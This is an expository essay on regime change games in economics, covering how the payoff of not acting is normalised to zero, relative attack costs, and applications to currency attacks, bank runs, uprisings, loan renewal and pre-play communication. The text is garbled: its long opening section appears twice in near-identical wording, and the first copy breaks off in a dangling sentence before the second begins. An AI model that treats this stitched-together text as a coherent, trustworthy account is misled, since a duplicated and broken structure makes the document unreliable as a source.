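# Regime change games with a fixed outside option: why not acting pays zero, and what is known about attack thresholds

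## The game: acting succeeds only if enough others act

A regime change game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A large number of people each choose whether to act against an existing arrangement, the status quo. If enough of them act, the status quo falls; otherwise it holds. Economists use the model mostly for financial crises, in which speculators sell a currency that a government has promised to hold at a fixed rate, or depositors withdraw their money from a bank. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, write the standard version with a single number θ (theta) for the strength of the status quo. The status quo falls if and only if the share of people who act is at least θ.

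People who do not act also get a payoff, which economists call the outside option. For example, a speculator who stays out of an attack keeps the money and can earn interest on it. Most models treat the outside option as fixed, meaning that people know it in advance and it does not depend on the state of the world or on what others do. This assumption is realistic in only some situations.

### An example in numbers

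Suppose that acting pays 12 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails, while not acting pays 6 either way.

| | Status quo falls | Status quo holds |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 12 | 2 |
| Do not act | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a person cares about the average payoff and puts the chance of success at p. Acting pays 12p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 10p on average, which equals 6, the payoff of not acting, when p is 0.4, so the person acts if p is at least 0.4. The payoff difference between acting and not acting gives the same threshold. Acting gains 6 if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 4/(4 + 6). This lowest acceptable probability is the relative cost of acting, c. Angeletos and colleagues include c directly in their payoffs: a successful attack pays 1 − c, a failed one pays −c, and not attacking pays zero.

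Other people affect the calculation only through p, the probability that the share of people acting reaches θ. A person may be unsure of p because they don't know how strong the status quo is, or because they don't know what everyone else will do. Removing the first doubt shows how much of the second remains.

### When everyone knows θ

Suppose everyone knows θ. If θ is at or below 0, the status quo falls even if nobody acts. An example of negative strength is a bank with losses so large that it will close next week whatever its depositors do. Acting pays 12 for certain and staying out pays 6, so everyone acts. Acting is then a dominant action, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

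If θ is above 1, the status quo survives even if everyone acts. Acting then yields 2 for certain and not acting yields 6, so not acting is the dominant action and nobody acts.

When θ is above 0 and no higher than 1, neither action is dominant and the outcome is open. Say θ is 0.5. If everyone acts, the attempt succeeds and each person gets 12, whereas anyone who stayed out would get 6. If nobody acts, each person gets 6, whereas anyone who acted alone would get 2, because one person does not noticeably change the share in a large population. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, in which each person's choice is the best one given everyone else's. A divided population is not an equilibrium. If 30 percent act, they fail and would have done better by staying out. If 70 percent act, they succeed, and the other 30 percent would have done better by joining.

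All of these people would rather have 12 than 6, but nothing in the game ensures that they reach the better outcome. A person who expects the others to stay at home does best to stay at home too, even with a correct belief about θ.

The two equilibria arise because the actions are strategic complements, meaning that acting becomes more attractive to each person as more others act. In this game, the payoff of acting is 2 if the share of people acting is below θ and 12 otherwise. Choosing a road has the opposite property, since each extra driver makes the road worse for the others, so people tend to spread out.

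The two equilibria also rest on the strong assumption that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Accurate private information does not make θ common knowledge, but a public announcement in a full room can. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) gives the town hall meeting as the standard case, because each person there can see that all the others are in the same position.

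Suppose each person privately reads θ with an error of at most 0.01. Someone who reads 0.30 knows that θ is above 0, so the status quo will not collapse by itself. To know that everybody else knows this too, a person needs a reading above 0.03, because other people's readings can be 0.02 lower and those people must allow for an error of their own. Each further layer of "everyone knows that everyone knows" requires another 0.02, so the person who reads 0.30 gets through fifteen layers and fails at the sixteenth. Morris and Shin argue that the missing layers matter in a crisis because speculators may attack a currency that every one of them believes to be sound if they are unsure what the others believe.

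### Currencies, banks, revolts and joint projects

Currency attacks are the best-known application. In the model of Morris and Shin, each speculator can pay a fee to sell one unit of the currency short, which means borrowing it and selling it in the hope of buying it back more cheaply. If the government abandons its fixed rate, an attacker gains the fall in the currency minus the fee. If the government holds on, the attacker loses the fee. A speculator who does not attack gets zero in both cases. The government defends the rate only while it values the rate more than the cost of defence, which rises with the share of speculators attacking and falls with the strength of the economy. Morris and Shin divide the economy's strength into three ranges, which they call unstable, ripe for attack and stable. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, had emphasised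 this division. The ranges closely match those in the numerical example, except that speculators could still break the fixed rate in the stable range if they all attacked. They don't attack because the currency would fall too little to cover the fee. Chamley (2002), in *Dynamic Speculative Attacks*, objects that such models let every attacker sell at the old rate, whereas a real speculator may arrive too late and get nothing.

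Bank runs fit this game less neatly. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) describes banks as vulnerable because they make loans that they cannot sell quickly at a high price, and fund them with deposits that customers can withdraw at any time. In the original model, from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig 1983), an investment of 1 grows to more than 1 if the bank leaves it alone for two periods, but returns only 1 if the bank interrupts it after one. The bank promises a little more than 1 to people who withdraw early, to insure those who turn out to need their money soon. If only those people withdraw early, the bank can pay everyone. If it has promised 1.25 and everyone withdraws at once, the money runs out after 80 percent of depositors have been paid. A depositor who expects a run therefore does best to join it.

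A bank run can be read as a regime change game in which withdrawing is the attack and the open bank is the status quo. But a depositor who does not withdraw has no fixed payoff, because money left in the bank pays well if the bank survives and perhaps nothing if it fails. One can also treat leaving the money in as the risky action. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, do this in a simplified bank where withdrawing returns the deposit in full however many others withdraw. This makes the outside option fixed but leaves out the queue.

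Angeletos and colleagues also mention political change, where a large number of citizens decide whether to move against a dictator. The strength θ becomes the share of the population that must rise before the regime gives way, and the low payoff of 2 is what people get for joining a failed uprising. The payoff of staying at home is harder to set, because a citizen who sits out a successful revolution still enjoys much of what the others won. Suppose that staying at home pays 10 after a success and 6 after a failure. Acting then gains only 2 when it succeeds and still loses 4 when it fails, so a citizen needs a two-thirds chance of success to act, where 0.4 was enough before.

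In a joint project, the "regime" is the status quo in which the project does not happen. Each investor either puts money into a plant that needs a minimum sum or keeps it in something safe. The old example is the stag hunt, in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. A fixed outside option is most natural in this setting, since the hare does not depend on what the other hunters do. With a small group, the threshold is usually a number of people, and a single investor is no longer negligible. If 6 investors out of 10 are needed, someone thinking of joining needs only five others. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a firm that relies on very short-term loans is in the same position. A lender who expects all the others to refuse renewal may do best to refuse too, even if the firm would be solvent had everyone renewed.

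### Crises as self-fulfilling beliefs

In *Models of Currency Crises*, Glick and Hutchison (2013) sort theories of currency crises into generations. In the first, a government covers a persistent budget deficit by printing money, which eventually makes its fixed exchange rate collapse. In the second, represented mainly by Obstfeld, the government could keep the fixed rate but weighs the harm of doing so. Defending a currency usually means raising interest rates, which hurts employment and banks. If speculators doubt the government's resolve, their selling makes the defence more harmful and may lead it to give up. In Obstfeld's own illustrative model, high unemployment can bring on a crisis with self-fulfilling features. Chamley describes the underlying game as an ordinary stag hunt with two equilibria, one in which the speculators cooperate and gain, and one in which they do not and nothing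 happens.

Diamond and Dybvig had already argued that a bank run needs no bad news about the bank itself. A shift in expectations is enough, and they list a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a negative government forecast, "or even sunspots" as possible triggers. (Economists have since used "sunspot" for any event that matters only because people think it does.) Diamond and Dybvig saw this as a strength of the model because it matched the apparently irrational way people run on banks.

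This account does not explain what causes the shift from one equilibrium to the other. Morris and Shin noted in 1998 that the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied European currencies to one another before the euro, had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own crisis. Concerted selling would have worked at any time in those periods. A theory with two equilibria cannot explain why the attacks came when they did, so anyone who uses it must bring in a trigger from outside. Morris and Shin added in their 2001 paper that it also does not explain why weak economies should suffer more crises than moderately strong ones, although most people believe that they do.

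Changing a payoff shows the problem more clearly. If the payoff of not acting in the example rises from 6 to 8, a person needs a 0.6 chance of success to act. Although this should make attacks rarer, the predictions stay the same: everyone acts when θ is at or below 0, nobody acts when it is above 1, and both outcomes remain possible in between. The same holds for any outside option between 2 and 12, as long as θ is common knowledge. Morris and Shin found something similar when they added a penalty on early withdrawals to their simplified bank. The penalty shifted the edges of the range with two equilibria, but both outcomes remained possible inside it.

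I would not push this criticism too far, and neither does the earlier literature deserve it in full.

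## The game: acting succeeds only if enough others act

A regime change game is a model from game theory in which many people each choose whether to act against the status quo, which falls only if enough of them act. Economists use the model mostly for financial crises, in which speculators sell a currency that a government has promised to hold at a fixed rate, or depositors empty a bank. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) gives the standard version, in which a single number θ (theta) represents the strength of the status quo, and the status quo falls if and only if the share of people who act is at least θ.

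People who do not act also receive a payoff. A speculator who stays out of an attack keeps the money and can earn interest on it. Economists call this payoff the outside option. Most models treat it as fixed, meaning that people know it in advance and that it does not depend on the state of the world or on what others do. This assumption fits some situations well and others poorly.

### An example in numbers

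Suppose that acting pays 12 if it succeeds and 2 if it fails, while not acting pays 6 either way.

| | Status quo falls | Status quo holds |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 12 | 2 |
| Do not act | 6 | 6 |

A person who puts the chance of success at p expects an average payoff of 12p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 10p, from acting. Not acting pays 6, so a person who cares about the average payoff acts if p is at least 0.4. The payoff difference between acting and not acting gives the same threshold. Compared with not acting, acting gains 6 if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, so it is worthwhile when 6p ≥ 4(1 − p), which again means p ≥ 0.4. This lowest acceptable probability is the relative cost of acting, c. Angeletos and colleagues include c directly in their payoffs. A successful attack pays 1 − c, a failed one pays −c, and not attacking pays zero.

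Other people affect a person's decision only through p, the probability that the share of people acting reaches θ. A person can be unsure of p for two reasons: they don't know how strong the status quo is, and they don't know what everybody else will do. Removing the first doubt shows how much of the second remains.

### When everyone knows θ

Suppose everyone knows θ, and θ is at or below 0. The status quo then falls even if nobody acts. A bank with negative strength, for example, has losses so deep that it will close next week whatever its depositors do. Acting pays 12 for certain and staying out pays 6, so everyone acts. Acting is a dominant action here, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

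If θ is above 1, the status quo survives even if everyone acts. Acting then yields 2 for certain and not acting yields 6, so not acting is the dominant action and nobody acts.

When θ is above 0 and at most 1, neither action is dominant, and the attempt can succeed or fail. Suppose θ is 0.5. If everyone acts, the attempt succeeds and each person gets 12, more than the 6 from staying out. If nobody acts, each person gets 6. The population is so large that one person acting alone would not noticeably change the share who act, so that person would fail and get 2. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that each person's choice is the best one given everyone else's choices. A divided population is not an equilibrium. If 30 percent act, they fail and would have done better by staying out, and if 70 percent act, the other 30 percent would have done better by acting.

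All of these people would rather have 12 than 6, but nothing in the game ensures that they reach the better outcome. A person who expects the others to stay at home is right to stay at home too, even with a correct belief about θ.

The two equilibria arise because the actions are strategic complements, meaning that acting becomes more attractive to each person as more others act. In this game, the payoff of acting is 2 until the share of people acting reaches θ, and 12 from then on. Choosing a road has the opposite property because each extra driver makes the road worse for the others, so people tend to spread out.

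The two equilibria also depend on the strong assumption that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows θ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A public announcement in a full room can make θ common knowledge, but accurate private information does not. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, give the town hall meeting as the standard case, because each person there can see that all the others are in the same position.

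Morris and Shin's argument can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose each person privately reads θ with an error of at most 0.01. Someone who reads 0.30 knows that θ is above 0, so the status quo will not collapse by itself. To know that everybody else knows this too, a person needs a reading above 0.03, because other people's readings can be 0.02 lower and those people must allow for an error of their own. Each further layer of "everyone knows that everyone knows" requires another 0.02. Counting their own knowledge as the first layer, the person who reads 0.30 can be sure of fifteen layers but not the sixteenth. For Morris and Shin, the missing layers matter in a crisis because speculators who all believe a currency is sound may still attack it if they are unsure what the others believe.

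### Currencies, banks, revolts and joint projects

Currency attacks are the best-known application. In the model of Morris and Shin, each speculator can borrow one unit of the currency and sell it, hoping to buy it back at a lower price. This short sale carries a fee. If the government abandons its fixed rate, the attacker gains the fall in the currency minus the fee. If the government holds on, the attacker loses the fee. A speculator who does not attack gets zero in both cases. The government defends the rate only while it values the rate more than the cost of defence, which rises with the share of speculators attacking and falls with the strength of the economy. Depending on that strength, Morris and Shin call the currency unstable, ripe for attack or stable. Obstfeld (1995) had emphasised this division in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*. The three ranges nearly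 match the numerical example, except that in the stable range the speculators could still break the fixed rate if they all attacked. They do not attack because the currency would fall by too little to cover the fee. Chamley (2002), in *Dynamic Speculative Attacks*, objects that such models let every attacker sell at the old rate, whereas a real speculator may arrive too late and get nothing.

Bank runs fit this game less neatly. Banks hold loans that they cannot sell quickly at a high price, while their customers can withdraw deposits at any time, a weakness described in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007). In the original model, from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983), an investment of 1 returns more than 1 after two periods, but only 1 if the bank interrupts it after one. To insure people who turn out to need their money soon, the bank promises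 a little more than 1 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the people who need their money soon withdraw early, the bank can pay everyone. If it has promised 1.25 and everyone withdraws early, the money runs out after the first 80 percent of the queue. A depositor who expects a run therefore does best to join it.

A bank run can be read as a regime change game in which withdrawing is the attack and the open bank is the status quo. But a depositor who does not withdraw has no fixed payoff, because money left in the bank pays well if the bank survives and perhaps nothing if it fails. The roles can also be reversed, so that leaving the money in is the gamble and withdrawing is the outside option. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, do this in a simplified bank where withdrawing returns the deposit in full however many others withdraw. This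 fixes the outside option but leaves out the queue of depositors.

Angeletos and colleagues also mention political change, in which a large number of citizens decide whether to move against a dictator. The strength θ becomes the share of the population that must rise before the regime gives way, and the low payoff of 2 represents the outcome for people who join a failed uprising. The payoff of staying at home is harder to specify, because a citizen who sat out a successful revolution still lives under the new government and enjoys much of what the others won. Suppose the payoff of staying at home is 10 after a success and 6 after a failure. Acting then gains only 2 when it succeeds and still loses 4 when it fails, so a citizen needs a two-thirds chance of success to act, up from 0.4.

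In a joint project, the "regime" is the status quo in which the project does not happen. For example, each investor either puts money into a plant that needs a minimum sum or keeps it in something safe. In the stag hunt, an old illustration, hunters can bring down a stag only together, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. A fixed outside option is most natural here, since the hare does not depend on what the other hunters do. In a small group, one usually counts heads. If 6 of 10 investors are needed, someone thinking of joining needs only five others, so a single investor is no longer negligible. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a firm funded by very short-term loans can fail in the same way. A lender who expects all the others to refuse renewal may do best to refuse too, even if the firm would be solvent had everyone renewed.

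### Crises as self-fulfilling beliefs

Speculators' beliefs can help cause a crisis in some theories of currency crises but not in others. *Models of Currency Crises* (Glick and Hutchison, 2013) sorts these theories into generations. In the first, a government covers a persistent budget deficit by printing money, so its fixed exchange rate must eventually collapse. In the second, whose main representative is Obstfeld, the government could keep the fixed rate but weighs the harm of doing so. Defending a currency often means raising interest rates, which hurts employment and banks. If speculators doubt the government's will to defend the rate, their selling makes defence more harmful and may lead the government to give up. Obstfeld illustrates this with a model in which high unemployment can bring on a crisis with self-fulfilling features. Chamley describes the underlying game as an ordinary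 stag hunt with two equilibria: the speculators cooperate and gain, or they do not and nobody gains or loses.

Diamond and Dybvig had already taken this view of banks. In their account, a shift in expectations can cause a run even without bad news about the bank itself. They list a bad earnings report, a run at some other bank, a negative government forecast, "or even sunspots" as possible triggers. (Economists use "sunspot" for any event that matters only because people think it does.) They counted this in the model's favour because it matched the apparently irrational way people run on banks.

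This account does not explain what moves an economy from one equilibrium to the other. Morris and Shin noted in 1998 that the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied European currencies to one another before the euro, had been vulnerable to attack for at least two years before the crisis of the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own crisis. In their view, concerted selling at any point in that time would have worked. A theory with two equilibria cannot explain why the attacks came when they did, so anyone who uses it must bring in the trigger from outside. Morris and Shin added in 2001 that the theory also does not explain why crises should be associated with weak economies, as intuition suggests.

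Raising the payoff of not acting in the example from 6 to 8 does not change what the theory predicts. A person now needs a 0.6 chance of success to act, which ought to make attacks rarer, but everyone still acts when θ is at or below 0, nobody acts when it is above 1, and both outcomes remain possible in between. The same holds for any outside option between 2 and 12, as long as θ is common knowledge. Morris and Shin found much the same thing when they added a penalty on early withdrawals to their simplified bank. The penalty shifted the edges of the range with two equilibria but left the outcome inside it as open as before.

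This criticism does not apply to every policy. Diamond and Dybvig drew firm conclusions from their model about measures that eliminate the bad equilibrium. If a bank announces that it will stop paying out once a certain share of deposits has been withdrawn, waiting becomes the dominant action for depositors who do not need their money early, and the run disappears. Government deposit insurance has the same effect, and in the simplest case, where the bank knows how many people will need money early, the government never has to pay. The theory does not help evaluate measures that only make an attack somewhat more expensive, such as the small cost on currency trades that economists were debating in the 1990s.

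The evidence from that decade also did not settle how often crises were self-fulfilling. Obstfeld thought recent econometric work supported the view that self-fulfilling mechanisms matter in practice. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, found the case weaker than some researchers had claimed, and thought it was generally very hard to distinguish an avoidable crisis from one that reasonable worries about the future had made inevitable.

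Much of the later theory starts instead from *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993). In a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games and each player sees them with some noise, so the payoffs are never common knowledge, even if everybody knows them almost exactly. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, only one outcome survives as the noise vanishes, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game, each player then takes the action that is best if the other player is equally likely to choose either one. Morris and Shin applied the idea to a large crowd of speculators and found a single critical strength below which the fixed rate always falls.

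Under this rule the outside option matters again. If two people with the payoffs from the example succeed only when both act, then at even odds of success acting gives each of them 7 on average. That is more than the 6 from staying out, so both act. If staying out gave 8 instead, both would stay out.

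## Why the payoff of not acting is set to zero

Most published regime change models set the payoff of not acting to zero, leaving out what people get when they don't act, such as the hare in a stag hunt, the interest on a speculator's money or a quiet evening at home. This loses nothing if economists only want to know who acts. But they need the actual payoff to work out what a loan is worth or whether people will tell each other the truth.

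### From three payoffs to one number

Subtracting 6, the payoff of not acting, from all three payoffs in the running example leaves a payoff of 6 or −4 for acting and 0 for not acting. This doesn't change anyone's choice, because a person comparing two average payoffs needs only the difference between them. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, build their general theory on this step. They start with a payoff for each action and then keep only the difference, which is enough to work out every best response.

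Dividing every payoff by 10, the gap between the success payoff and the failure payoff, also leaves the best choices unchanged, because dividing by a positive number cannot turn a gain into a loss.

| Payoffs | Act and succeed | Act and fail | Do not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| After subtracting 6 | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| After dividing by 10 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The gain and the loss in the last row always add up to 1, so the loss alone describes the row. Here the loss is 0.4, which is the relative cost c. In general, c equals the outside option minus the failure payoff, divided by the success payoff minus the failure payoff. Because c is a probability rather than a head count, it doesn't depend on how many people success requires.

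Economists call this restatement of the payoffs a normalisation, and it makes some different situations look alike. If the outside option rises from 6 to 8, the last row becomes 0.4, −0.6 and 0. A fee of 2 on acting, with the outside option still at 6, produces the same row. The difference doesn't matter to a person deciding whether to act, but it does to a government choosing between the two policies, because a fee raises money from those who act, while somebody has to pay for a better outside option.

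Subtraction can use different numbers for success and failure, as long as both actions lose the same amount in each case, but division has to use one number throughout. Suppose a speculator pays a fee of 4 to attack a currency and thinks the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. In a weak economy the attack succeeds and the currency falls by 10, so the speculator gains 6. In a strong economy the attack fails and the speculator loses 4, although the currency would have fallen by 5 if the attack had succeeded. The average is a gain of 1, so attacking is worthwhile. Dividing each result by the fall that a successful attack would cause, 10 and 5, gives 0.6 and −0.8. Their average is −0.1, so the speculator would wrongly stay out.

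In the currency model of Morris and Shin, a successful attack earns less when the economy is stronger, because the currency falls by less. They leave the payoffs in money, and their speculators have no single c. With a fee of 4, a speculator needs a 40 percent chance of success if the currency would fall by 10 and an 80 percent chance if it would fall by 5. Angeletos and colleagues make every successful attack worth the same, so they can use one c for everybody.

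### Zero is a choice of units, fixed is an assumption

The payoff table can show zero for not acting even when the outside option is not fixed. The citizen in the earlier example gets 10 for staying at home if the revolution succeeds and 6 if it fails. Subtracting 10 from both success payoffs and 6 from both failure payoffs makes the payoff of staying at home zero in either case. The table then has a zero in the same place as the hunter's, even though the citizen's original payoff from staying at home depended on other people and the hunter's payoff from the hare did not.

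Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, does this explicitly in a model of citizens facing a dictator who uses propaganda. If an uprising succeeds, citizens who took part get a benefit B, and those who stayed at home get a free-rider benefit F, which is no larger than B. Taking part costs L if the regime falls and H if it survives, where H is at least as large as L. Edmond combines these four numbers into one opportunity cost of taking part, H/(H − L + B − F), which is c. Citizens take part only if B − F is larger than L. Otherwise c is at least 1, and no one takes part even if success is certain. In the running example, that happens when staying at home after a success pays 12, as much as joining does.

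The model's main weakness is B − F, because most of a revolution's benefits also go to people who stayed away. Edmond suggests that B − F may represent better treatment under the new government, but finds this more convincing for a small group whose members know each other than for an anonymous crowd. For a crowd, B − F also has to include motives such as avoiding the shame of having stayed away.

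Edmond's case is still fairly simple because the payoff of staying at home depends on other people only through whether the regime falls. This changes c but leaves it a single number, so the game works as it would with a fixed outside option. Harder problems arise when the payoff of not acting varies with the strength of the regime or, for a given outcome, with the number of people who act. In the first case, c changes with θ. In the second, acting may become less attractive as more people act, in which case actions are no longer strategic complements. For example, a depositor's payoff from withdrawing depends on the length of the queue. The outside option of someone who can wait and attack next month also depends on what everyone else does this month.

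Setting the payoff of not acting to zero is a simplification even for currency attacks, the standard case. Morris and Shin remark in *Global Games* that the speculator's fee can also represent the difference in interest rates between two currencies. The fee then includes the outside option, which is the interest the speculator gives up by selling the currency. The model keeps the fee constant, but a central bank under attack often raises interest rates, so the payoff of staying out would be highest when most people are attacking.

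### Which choice is the safe one

In regime change games, a lender who renews a loan is acting, because renewing pays off only if enough other lenders renew too. A lender who takes the money and leaves has chosen the outside option. Calling this "not acting" is misleading because it sounds like doing nothing.

Morris and Shin's *Global Games* includes a simple version of this among its applications. A lender who renews gets 1 if the borrower's project succeeds and 0 if it fails. A lender who refuses gets the collateral that secures the loan, which is worth κ, a number between 0 and 1. The status quo here is the project, which fails unless at least a share θ of lenders renew. With these payoffs, c equals κ.

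Ui (2024), in *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games*, uses the term "safe action" for a choice whose payoff doesn't depend on the state or on what others do. Not attacking a currency is a safe action, and so is refusing to renew a loan. But a currency crisis happens when many people take the risky action, while a debt crisis happens when many take the safe one. Authors who write about lenders still often call the refusal an attack. For example, Basak and Zhou (2020), in *Diffusing Coordination Risk*, present a general game in which people decide one after another whether to attack a regime, and apply it to runs on a borrower whose loans come due on different dates. The outside option in a given paper is the action with the constant payoff, whatever its label.

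### How published models write the payoff

Papers differ in the payoff they assign to not acting, even though the choice supposedly does not matter. *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012) studies a joint project in which a planner can subsidise some of the investors. It sets the payoff of not investing to zero, while investors pay a cost k and receive a benefit b if the project succeeds. The paper writes c for this cost, which is an amount of money and not a probability. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans, 2023) also studies subsidies, but starts from a two-person example in which the payoff of not taking part is −x, where x is a state of the world that nobody observes exactly.

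| Work | What acting means | Success | Failure | Not acting | Relative cost c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and Shin, currency model | Selling a currency that may fall by D, for a fee t | D − t | −t | 0 | t/D, which rises with the economy's strength |
| Morris and Shin, debt example | Renewing a loan | 1 | 0 | κ | κ |
| Angeletos and colleagues | Attacking the status quo | 1 − c | −c | 0 | c |
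| Sákovics and Steiner | Investing | b − k | −k | 0 | k/b |
| Edmond | Joining an uprising | B − L | −H | F if the regime falls, 0 if not | H/(H − L + B − F) |
| Heijmans, two-person example | Joining a project, without a subsidy | b − k | −k | −x | (k − x)/b |

Heijmans shows that behaviour depends little on which action's payoff contains a given term. In the two-person example, x lowers the payoff of staying out. In the general model, x raises the payoff of taking part, and staying out pays a constant, which Heijmans notes is in some cases best seen as the cost of taking part. In both, x raises the gain from taking part over staying out. The outside option in the two-person example is random because x is uncertain, but there is an equivalent game in which the outside option is a known constant.

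Sákovics and Steiner have a good reason not to divide by the benefit, because their planner pays subsidies in money and c is a ratio with no monetary units. An investor with a cost of 6 and a benefit of 10 behaves the same as one with a cost of 60 and a benefit of 100, since both have a c of 0.6. But a subsidy of 2 lowers the small investor's c to 0.4 and the large investor's only to 0.58. The amount a person would pay for better information also depends on the size of the stakes, which c leaves out.

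### What a loan is worth

Morris and Shin use their debt example to ask what the loan is worth before anyone learns how the borrower is doing. That value depends on the outside option in two ways. The project succeeds if the share of lenders who refuse to renew is below h/z, where h is the health of the borrower's business and z measures how fragile the borrower is. When lenders have very accurate private information, they behave as if every share of refusals, from none to all, were equally likely. For h between 0 and z, the chance that the share is below h/z is therefore h/z. A lender renews if this chance exceeds κ, so the project fails whenever h is at or below zκ.

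That event has probability P(zκ), so the lender gets κ with that probability and 1 otherwise, and the loan is worth 1 − (1 − κ)P(zκ). The table below gives the results when z is 10 and h follows a standard normal distribution.

| Collateral κ | Chance that the project fails | Value of the loan | Value in excess of the collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
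| 0.2 | 98% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | almost 100% | 0.50 | almost 0 |

More collateral protects each lender if the project fails, which also makes each lender quicker to leave. Collateral of 0.2 would raise the loan's value from 0.50 to 0.60 if the chance of failure stayed at 50 percent, but with that much collateral the project almost always fails, so the value falls to 0.22. The value is lowest when collateral is about 0.16. Above that, it rises with collateral, which makes up more and more of the loan's value.

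The last column shows what remains when the outside option is set to zero. It correctly measures how much the lenders gain from being able to renew, but it would be badly wrong as a price, because a loan with collateral of 0.5 would look worthless when it is worth 0.50. The mistake is obvious in this example, but it is easier to make when a paper starts from the normalised payoffs and then compares policies that change the outside option.

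The dip in value depends on the parameters. Morris and Shin chose a fragile borrower, whose project survives only if fewer than a tenth of the lenders leave when h is 1. With z at 1 instead of 10, the value rises steadily, from 0.50 without collateral to 0.54 with collateral of 0.2 and 0.65 with collateral of 0.5. Under the same normal distribution, a little collateral lowers the value only if z is above about 1.25. Morris and Shin think the effect matters in practice, and argue that it can help explain why Robert Merton's standard theory of debt pricing fits the data imperfectly.

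### Whether success is good

With a fixed outside option, normalisation at least preserves the players' own ranking of the two equilibria. In the running example, 12 is better than 6 before normalisation, and 0.6 is better than 0 after it. Without a fixed outside option, normalisation can change even this ranking, as the following payoffs show when compared with the original ones.

| | Status quo falls | Status quo holds |
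|---|---|---|
| Act | 12 | 10 |
| Do not act | 6 | 14 |

People who act still get 6 more than those who don't if the status quo falls, and 4 less if it holds, so c is still 0.4 and people behave as before. But now everybody gets 14 if nobody acts and 12 if everybody does, so the fall of the status quo leaves them all worse off, as a bank run does depositors. The normalised table is the same in both games, with 0.6 for a successful attack and 0 for staying out, so a reader who used it to judge welfare would wrongly conclude that everyone gains from a run.

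Morris and Shin make the general point in *Global Games* that whether people act depends on the payoff difference, averaged over every possible share of others acting, while the best choice for the group depends on how the payoff of acting when everyone acts compares with the payoff of not acting when nobody does. These two comparisons generally give different answers, and the payoff difference is enough only for the first. Neither includes the payoffs of people outside the game, such as the taxpayers behind a central bank.

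### Talking before acting

Players might coordinate better if they could tell each other what they know. Morris and Shin examine this using an argument from Sandeep Baliga and Stephen Morris. Whether communication helps depends on a payoff that normalisation removes.

Two people decide whether to invest, and each has a slightly noisy private estimate of the project's return, r. If both invest, each gets r. A person who invests alone gets r − 1, and a person who doesn't invest gets 0. When r is between 0 and 1, both gain by investing together, but neither wants to invest alone. If they don't talk first, each invests only if their estimate of r is above one half, so they miss many good projects.

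We can add a bonus δ (delta), possibly negative, that each person receives whenever the other invests, whether or not they invest themselves. The bonus cancels out of the payoff difference between investing and not investing, so it changes nothing if the two can't talk. If they can, the result depends on the sign of δ.

Suppose that δ is −0.1 and r is 0.3. Without communication, the two would not invest. If they can talk, there is an equilibrium in which both report their estimates honestly and both invest whenever the combined estimate of r is above 0.1. Each then gets 0.2 from this project. They can be honest because a person who does not plan to invest has no reason to persuade the other to invest.

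With δ at +0.1, someone who estimates r at −0.2 will never invest but gains 0.1 if the other person does, and so would gladly describe the project as excellent. Since the other person knows this, honest reports that lead to the best result are no longer an equilibrium. Vaguer messages may still help a little.

In a game with a fixed outside option, δ is exactly zero. Full honesty works up to that value and fails for any positive bonus, so the assumption matters a good deal in any model in which people communicate. It fits the stag hunt but not the uprising, where people who stay at home want others to take the risk and so have a motive to exaggerate the regime's weakness.

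### Risk aversion and wealth

The two steps of normalisation apply to utilities, which measure how much a result is worth to a person, and not directly to sums of money. Utilities and sums of money are interchangeable only for someone who cares solely about the average amount of money. Most people dislike risk, and for them the same sums can produce different values of c.

A common way to describe such a person is logarithmic utility, in which each doubling of money is worth the same. If the 12, 2 and 6 of the running example are all the money the person will have, c rises from 0.4 to 0.61. Give the person another 100 in savings, and c falls back to 0.41, because a possible loss of 4 now hardly matters. For someone indifferent to risk, adding 100 to every payoff changes nothing at all. (Subtracting 6 before converting to utilities would not even be possible here, since it leaves a negative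 sum, and a negative number has no logarithm.)

Savings can also depend on the outcome. Suppose they are worth 100 if the status quo holds and only 50 if it falls, as they might be for someone with money in a currency under attack. Attacking still gains 6 or loses 4 in money, but c is now only 0.27. The attack pays out when the rest of the person's wealth shrinks, so it works as insurance. People with the most to lose from a devaluation may be among the first to sell.

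Guimarães and Morris (2007), in *Risk and Wealth in a Model of Self-fulfilling Currency Crises*, allow speculators to differ in this way and to choose how much to sell. They find that risk-averse speculators have a surprisingly large influence on the attack. Sákovics and Steiner see this as consistent with the result in their own model that subsidies are most effective when they go to people who gain relatively little from success. Risk aversion also lowers the utility of a successful attack.

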